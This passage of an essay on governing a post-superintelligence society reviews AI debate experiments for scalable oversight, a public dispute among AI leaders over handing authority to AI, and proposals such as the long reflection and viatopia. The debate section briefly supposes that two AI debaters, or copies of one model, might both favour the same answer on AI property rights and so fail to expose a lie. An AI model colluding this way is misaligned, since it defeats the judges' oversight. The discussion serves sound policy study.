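Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tried this with questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For each question they wrote a true statement and a false one. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in three short turns, with one copy defending each statement. Human judges chose which statement they thought was true before the debate and again after reading it. In another version, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was sometimes the false one.

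| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, after hearing a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several judges with weighted votes, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

A single adviser did not help at all, which counts against a plan to ask one superintelligence and think hard about its answer. Debate did help, but individual judges still got more than 40 per cent of questions wrong, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though that fall could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than an incorrect one.

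*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps AI judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking when they had a critic. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added no measurable improvement.

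Very weak judges may do better when their AI advisers cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3 per cent on average, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

The gaps in ability between these judges and the debaters were small compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence. In the widest gap that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge working alone could solve an eighth of the logic problems and the debater could solve five eighths. They also cite earlier research on four oversight games, in which every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

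The experimenters also knew the right answers, so they could measure whether debate helped. Nobody has a known right answer to check against when the question is which form of society is best. And debate exposes a lie only if one side gains by exposing it. Two AI systems debating how much property AI systems may own might both prefer the same answer, and copies of one model almost certainly would.

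### Taking advice and handing over authority

Someone could accept everything Bostrom says about deferring to a superintelligence's beliefs and still want people to make the decisions, just as a patient can believe her doctor's diagnosis and still refuse the operation. In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand those decisions over.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dean Ball, who wrote *The Silent Consensus* about this view, told Axios that it is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that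 in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei suggested in a 2024 essay that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both spoke against giving up human control, without naming Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to say he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that carries out a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). In his post, quoted at length in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared rule by AI to autocracy. He doubts that autocrats make better decisions, but argued that even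 if they did, people should not give up self-government to get them. He would rather use AI to help citizens find common ground and reach compromises. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks on the topic.

Castro suggests that Altman and Amodei may disagree less than they appear to, since both say they oppose a handover. The harder problem is where to draw Amodei's line. People who want machines to drive can point to accident statistics, because nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better and anyone can count them. Sharing out a country's income can also look like a task, but people disagree about what doing it well means, and settling that disagreement is a large part of what governments are for. So the case for handing over a decision is strongest where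 people agree on the aim and can check the result.

Advice can also turn into authority without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a ministry's AI adviser was right in 99 of the last 100 checkable cases. An official who overrules it will probably be wrong, and will have to justify the decision. Before long nobody overrules it, though the minister still has a formal veto, and after 20 years nobody in the ministry can do the work without it. *Being Against Handoverism* quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who thinks that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals. AI systems therefore remain advisers only if the people they advise can refuse the advice and manage without it.

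One way to preserve that ability is to limit the adviser. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with the ability to monitor their systems. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. But an adviser that people can easily follow is less likely to tell them something they could never have worked out themselves. People who accept such a limit will have to answer some of the hardest questions about their society without much help, or wait until they can safely ask a better adviser.

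## Is the question premature, and which parts of it cannot wait?

There are better arguments for Leitl's advice to concentrate on the present than the ones he gave Finney. Karl Popper offered one in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which he wrote in New Zealand while the Nazis ruled his native Austria. He called it his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. The book criticises Plato's *Republic*, which Popper read as a plan to stop all political change through rigid classes, censorship and philosopher kings. Classicists found errors in his reading of Plato, but his objection to such plans doesn't depend on that reading.

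Popper distinguished utopian engineers, who plan the whole of society and judge each step by whether it brings the plan closer, from piecemeal engineers, who try to fix the worst evils of the day one at a time. *The Politics of Democracy*, a review from 1951, quotes his warning that a utopian plan needs "a strong centralized rule of a few". Millions of people won't agree on every detail of an ideal society, so somebody has to overrule them. People with very different ideals can still agree that hunger is bad. Piecemeal reformers also learn more from their mistakes, because a government that changes its taxes, schools and courts in the same year can't tell which change caused a later fall in crime.

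This is sensible advice for people who know little about their society's future inhabitants. But reforms affect one another, and a series of small improvements can lead to quite a bad result overall.

### Eight possible societies

The philosopher Gerald Gaus studied this problem in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* and restated his argument for critics in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems* (Gaus 2018). He borrowed the biologist Stuart Kauffman's model of genes, in which each gene can be on or off and its effect on an organism's fitness may depend on the state of other genes. Gaus replaced genes with institutions and fitness with justice.

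A small example shows how it works. Suppose that people can copy themselves, and that a town has to decide whether making a copy requires a licence, whether copies may vote, and whether the police may inspect private computers without a warrant. That makes eight possible societies, with invented scores out of 100:

| Licences | Votes for copies | Inspections | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
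| No | No | No | Some owners mistreat their copies | 50 |
| No | No | Yes | The police rescue some of these copies | 60 |
| Yes | No | No | Unlicensed copies live in hiding | 40 |
| No | Yes | No | A rich faction buys a majority | 30 |
| Yes | No | Yes | The police hunt down unlicensed copies | 55 |
| No | Yes | Yes | A bought majority controls the police | 20 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Copies have a say, but nobody has much privacy | 85 |
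| Yes | Yes | No | Copies have a say, and people keep their privacy | 100 |

The town starts at 50, with none of the three rules. A piecemeal reformer tries each change separately and finds that only inspections help, so the town adopts them and moves to 60. From there, any one change makes things worse, so reform stops. The best society was two changes away at the start and is now three away.

People often have to choose between improving their society now and making it more like the ideal, a dilemma Gaus calls "The Choice". In his example, market forces set incomes and officials decide on public goods such as roads. Letting voters decide on public goods would bring this society closer to a democratic socialist ideal, but might make it less just for a time, because the rich could dominate the vote. Putting officials in charge of incomes might make it more just but less like the ideal.

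How often this happens depends on how much the rules interact. If each rule had the same effect whatever the others were, improving one rule at a time would always lead to the best society. If the rules interacted so strongly that the scores were in effect random, each of the eight societies would have a one in four chance of scoring higher than all three of its neighbours, so on average there would be two peaks. With 20 rules there would be about 50,000 peaks among roughly a million societies. Real institutions lie between these extremes. Gaus cites fieldwork by the political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that the rules of actual institutions depend heavily on one another.

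Gaus urges caution because nobody has the table. Anyone who did would adopt licences and votes together. He thinks people can reliably judge only societies close to their own, because all their evidence comes from there. They may be sure that inspections would help but can only guess about the society that scores 100. As they get nearer to it, they will learn more and will probably change their minds about whether it is ideal.

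Wiens (2017) objected that thinking of reform as finding a way through a landscape can mislead people as well as help them. A simpler view is that we can list the feasible societies, rank them and pick the best, regardless of how far each is from the present one. Gaus replied that a manufacturer can't rank products that nobody has designed yet, so it has to start from the product it already makes. This is a good answer, but he also accepts that people with different outlooks measure distance differently. Someone who thinks of licences and votes as parts of one thing, citizenship for copies, would see the best society as a single step from the present. Gaus therefore wants an open society in which people with different outlooks can learn from one another, even if some of them barely understand each other's views.

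All of this supports waiting only while society stays roughly as it is. If copying suddenly became a thousand times cheaper, the town's score might fall from 50 to 10 without any change in the rules. People would then face unfamiliar conditions whether or not they had chosen to explore them.

### When is it safe to leave a question for later?

Many people who expect superintelligence argue that work on problems other than its goals can wait. If the first superintelligence has the wrong goals, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it has the right goals, it can solve the remaining problems better than we can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, accepts this argument in some cases, such as drug discovery, where there is less point in searching by hand today if AI will soon be much better at it. But the paper also describes several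 conditions under which deferral fails.

A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country before superintelligence exists. A later superintelligence could in principle tell everyone how to share power again, but the group would control it.

**The chance to act disappears.** This can happen in three ways:

- Early rules set precedents. Countries are already working out norms for autonomous weapons, and the last major agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged.
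- Some things take years however clever the advisers are, such as negotiating a treaty, training officials or replacing a leader in the middle of a term.
- People lose their reasons to agree once they know who has won.

Help from superintelligent advisers may not reach the people who need it. An adviser may serve only a few company executives or flatter politicians. A civil service's purchasing rules may keep its staff from using the best systems.

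Delays matter more when technology changes faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technical progress in a decade, and ask readers to imagine the last hundred years at that speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. A treaty that took five years to negotiate would come into force after the equivalent of 50 years of technical progress.

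An agreement to share power is easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China have an even chance of getting to superintelligence first, and the winner could take everything. Suppose also that each values a share of the world's resources by its square root, so that the first tenth is worth much more than the last. A guaranteed half is then worth about 0.71, while an even chance of everything is worth only 0.5 on average, so both should sign an agreement to share equally. After the race, the winner no longer wants the deal because it can keep everything, which is worth 1.

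This argument has two weaknesses. A government that valued every extra galaxy as much as the first would gain nothing by signing early, and Carlsmith's locusts would value galaxies this way. An early promise is also of little use unless someone can make the winner keep it, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very challenging.

### Which designs can wait?

Under these tests, the choice of a final form of society can easily wait. For example, nobody has to decide this decade what welfare payments a restaurant's purchasing program should receive. Later people will know whether such programs have interests, and they will lose nothing if we leave the decision to them. The exception is that somebody else may impose a final form first, but the remedy is to stop them, which doesn't require designing an alternative.

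Whether part of a base layer can wait depends on the rule. A guaranteed right to move between communities of software minds can wait until such communities exist. A limit on buying votes through copying can't wait that long. In the town where ten emulations copied themselves daily, the ordinary voters could still have passed a limit on the sixth day, but not on the seventh. The town needed some limit before copying began, even if it didn't yet know which limit was ideal.

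Decisions about who first gets power and resources are the hardest to postpone. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a country that took control of industry in space could dominate other countries without attacking them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to Russia, which expanded its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons. Two revolutions later, the modern state still benefits from that land. The first claims to other stars might last even longer.

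But postponing an allocation can require an early agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, or to send them only with widespread approval. Governments would then have time to ask better-informed advisers who should own the stars.

Some of the work on procedures for deciding later can't wait. Whoever is in office when superintelligence arrives will choose which questions to ask it and whether to publish the answers. People also have to settle beforehand who may take part in deciding.

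Acting early is also risky. If a space treaty will last 60 years, that is as much a reason to worry about what it says as to help draft it, because the drafters know so little. They could reduce this danger by making a rule expire after, say, ten years unless governments renew it. An expiry date wouldn't help with property, though, because by then the owners might be strong enough to ignore any new rule.

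### Working early on the wrong problem

Thinking about a question early can also waste effort. Robin Hanson took this view of AI risk, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He thought people would know more later, so a large immediate effort needed a compelling reason.

The philosopher Toby Ord had set out the considerations on both sides five years earlier in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He called the main argument for waiting "nearsightedness". The further away a danger is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take, so early work may address the wrong danger or propose the wrong remedy. Others may also do the same work later with better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

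He gave four reasons for starting some kinds of work early:

- If people are heading in the wrong direction, it is better to find out soon.
- Someone who learns a skill early can use it for longer.
- Effort can multiply. An hour spent recruiting people to a cause might produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Some work has to proceed in stages, as when builders finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next.

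Ord would put off work such as writing detailed constitutions for emulations, since the first transhuman agents may be quite different from emulations. By contrast, a proof that no voting rule can meet certain conditions stays true whatever kinds of minds appear, and people who have practised designing institutions can apply their skill to a problem they didn't foresee. The work also has to be done in order, since a government can't build a record of copies until it has decided what counts as one mind.

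A simple calculation combines Ord's argument with the conditions for deferral. Suppose a study of some rule is worth 10 if it fits the problem people eventually face, and nothing otherwise. A study done now with a 10 per cent chance of fitting is worth 1 on average. A study done in 2040 will certainly fit, but it is worthless if somebody has already settled the matter. Waiting is therefore better if the question has more than a 10 per cent chance of still being open in 2040. Welfare for purchasing programs probably meets that condition. For a rule on who may claim asteroids, work done now might have a 60 per cent chance of fitting, and the question only a 30 per cent chance of staying open, in which case it is better to start now.

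Nobody knows these probabilities well, partly because nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive. In 2014 Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. In a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, he told Wiblin (2026) that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and that AI systems improving themselves probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he stressed the word "probably". In his essay *Broad Timelines*, he argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates and consider the whole portfolio of work rather than rely on one forecast. A group that did so might draft an emergency rule on copying in case the change comes in three years, and train lawyers and economists in case it takes twenty.

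### The long reflection

One way to keep questions open is to stop anyone from answering them too soon. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a very low level and keep it there. It should then enter a "long reflection", a period of thinking about what is worth wanting, and only afterwards set out to achieve it. People would hold back from bold actions that might be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology, until they were confident about the broad aim.

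Supporters of a long reflection have suggested that it last anywhere from centuries to a million years. MacAskill once imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which is a thousandth of one per cent of humanity's time if it lasts a billion years. In a podcast excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he argues that people throughout history have confidently made terrible moral mistakes. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, so MacAskill thinks we are probably making similarly serious mistakes.

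Robin Hanson (2021) made two objections in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, the first of which concerns enforcement. Great changes usually come from many small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades these changes can become far too difficult to undo. Nobody decided to replace village life with city life, for example. A government that wanted to prevent every change of this kind would have to interfere in ordinary life much more than one that only had to prevent nuclear war. Ord hoped that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough, but such rules would stop only the exceptional dangers.

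Hanson also objects that the reflection might never end. People who grew up in a static world of debate might think it ideal, and if leaving it required a strong consensus, a small group could block any proposal to do so. Suppose ten blocs each have a veto, and each independently has a 50% chance of being willing to stop in any given century. All ten would agree in one century out of 1,024, so the reflection would last about 100,000 years on average.

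Both objections are strong against a general freeze but much weaker against a ban on a few specific acts. Even Hanson allows that it might be possible to slow change in limited areas for limited times.

Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) points out that making humanity safe before the reflection begins could mean settling questions the reflection is meant to examine. Removing the danger of nuclear war, for example, might require a world government, and whether to have one is such a question. So is whether to make people more intelligent so that they reflect better, or to extend their lives so that they can see the end of the debate. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* concludes that safety and keeping options open may have to be traded off continually, in which case it makes little sense to finish one before starting the other.

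Stocker also argues that a reflection could break down. Whoever settles the galaxy first might gain so much that waiting looks foolish, and the more each group expects others to break the agreement, the more reason it has to break it too. Stocker thinks the best reply is that the reflection could be very short. A computer the size of a planet might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, while all the human thinking in history took roughly 10<sup>36</sup> operations. But somebody would have to build this computer first, and people could make irreversible mistakes in the meantime.

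More thinking may not lead to agreement. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and often don't notice how bad they are. Repairing these flaws will take a long time and may fail. Stocker doubts that there is a single answer. Athens and Sparta each achieved things the other valued, but perhaps no city could have achieved all of them.

### Viatopia

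MacAskill now prefers a more general aim. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), he proposes aiming for a viatopia, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. He compares it to the high ground that lost travellers climb to see where they are. The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia, and he mentions Nozick's framework and Alexander's Archipelago as others.

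He criticises utopians because nearly every past utopia looks dreadful to later generations. But he thinks piecemeal engineering is not enough either. Many huge problems will come at once as superintelligence arrives, and someone who only fixes the most urgent one has no way to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer.

His exact definition is that a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile, judged from today by a very intelligent and well-informed observer. If that observer could list 10,000 equally likely futures, it would be roughly the best one on the list. Setting its value at 100, some invented societies compare as follows:

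| Possible futures | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|
| 45 for certain | 45 | No |
| 60 per cent chance of 90, otherwise 0 | 54 | Yes |
| 51 per cent chance of 100, otherwise extinction at 0 | 51 | Yes |
| 60 per cent chance of 100, otherwise a dystopia at −50 | 40 | No |

The third society surprisingly counts as a viatopia, even though it has nearly an even chance of dying out. MacAskill offers another definition for people who don't think value can be measured on such a scale. It requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one, so the third society would not qualify.

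Nobody can check either definition directly, so MacAskill also lists things that would help a society whatever its aims. He calls them societal primary goods, after John Rawls's "primary goods", the things any rational person would want, such as health and freedom of thought. His provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction well. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should tend to win, a wide range of futures should stay possible, and the whole arrangement should be hard to overturn.

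The items on the list can conflict. An arrangement that nobody can easily overturn makes some futures harder to reach, including any in which people want a different arrangement. Scientific knowledge can raise the risk of catastrophe. The list also gives less guidance than MacAskill hopes on whether to speed AI up or slow it down, because wealth is a reason to speed it up and safety is a reason to slow it down. To decide, one still needs to know how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

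One reader of the essay complained that it relies on a "we" that doesn't exist, because most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where society should go, and expecting them to agree is itself utopian. Another suggested that society should never leave viatopia, in case what looks like an excellent final vision turns out to be narrow. That would remove the danger of a mistaken final choice, but it would also make the waystation permanent, which MacAskill was trying to avoid. The same reader asked whether an aligned superintelligence wouldn't answer such questions much better than humans. It might, but people would have to keep the questions open until they could consult it safely.

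### Directions without a destination

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) try to give advice without describing any end state. They ask how superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those priorities are now. If a government gives an aim emphasis *X* today, it should give that aim emphasis *f*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*X*) in the special circumstances *Y*. They call this a vector field approach, because a vector field assigns a direction to every point on a map.

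Suppose one party gives economic equality a weight of 2 out of 10 and another gives it 6. If *f* simply adds 2, they should raise their weights to 4 and 8. They still disagree, but both have learned that they should give equality more weight. This works only if the same circumstances push many outlooks in similar directions. Otherwise, *f* would just be a long list of separate advice for each ideology.

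Bostrom and colleagues find several such directions, one of which concerns generosity. Paying everybody in the world $40,000 a year would have been impossible in 2017, but it would take only 5 per cent of output if the economy were 50 to 75 times larger. Even people who care very little about the poor should be willing to pay so small a share. Whether any of the powerful are completely selfish then matters more than how generous they are on average. Another direction concerns risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger of creating a superintelligence, so fairness requires that she share the benefits too.

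| Area | What they would give more weight to |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Fast but safe progress, less chaos, and a way to stabilise the world if coordination is about to fail |
| Allocation | Some benefit for everyone, at least a little generosity, and continuity in who holds wealth and power |
| Population | Preventing the mistreatment of digital minds, and coordinating how many people create |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding, quick decisions, and rules that can adapt |

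They claim only to be "somewhat neutral" between outlooks, and some entries need that qualification. Continuity appeals to people who have wealth and power to lose, or who fear that these will become more concentrated, while someone with nothing might welcome an upheaval. The plan to stabilise the world might involve worldwide surveillance or a single ruling authority, and a person who fears tyranny more than disaster could reasonably refuse it.

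The approach also does not specify how large each change should be. Quick decisions and continuity conflict when a government wants to rewrite its constitution in a week. Even so, directions are easier to defend than destinations when nobody can see far ahead, for the same reason that Gaus trusts judgements about nearby societies. Directions are also less vulnerable to the nearsightedness Ord describes, because a government that has moved a short way in the wrong direction can usually turn back.

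### Are open options neutral?

The long reflection, viatopia and much of the advice about deferral rest on keeping options open. This already involves designing a society, because options close when somebody uses them, and keeping them open means stopping people from doing certain things. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* notes that the long reflection would welcome some kinds of competition and rule out others. People moving from one society to another would count as evidence that the new one was better, but a society having more children, growing richer or winning more wars would not. Nobody would be allowed to settle the stars. These rules would exclude in advance the view that growth is a large part of what makes a society good.

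Waiting also closes options for people alive now. Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence might soon lead to treatments that stop ageing. For an 80-year-old, a 20-year delay probably means death. A longer delay may still be right if it greatly reduces the risk to everyone, but it sacrifices one group's options to protect another's. By Stocker's count, a 10,000-year reflection would require 500 generations to make sacrifices for descendants more distant from them than the pyramid builders are from us.

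A society also cannot keep every option open at once. If a majority may change any rule, it can vote to abolish elections and leave later majorities with no say. A constitution that forbids that vote closes one option to protect the rest. The society needs at least one base rule that stays fixed, as Atkins did in his argument with Sandberg.

Keeping options open is therefore a social design, though it specifies much less than a list of welfare entitlements for superintelligences. Its defenders have to say which options they mean, who would enforce the restrictions, and how people could end them. These questions are fairly easy to answer for a ten-year ban on probes to other stars. Enforcers would have to stop a small number of visible launches, and voters who dislike the ban could let it expire after losing ten years. A ban that lasts until everybody agrees on what is good would require the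 same enforcement, but a single person could prolong it by continuing to object.
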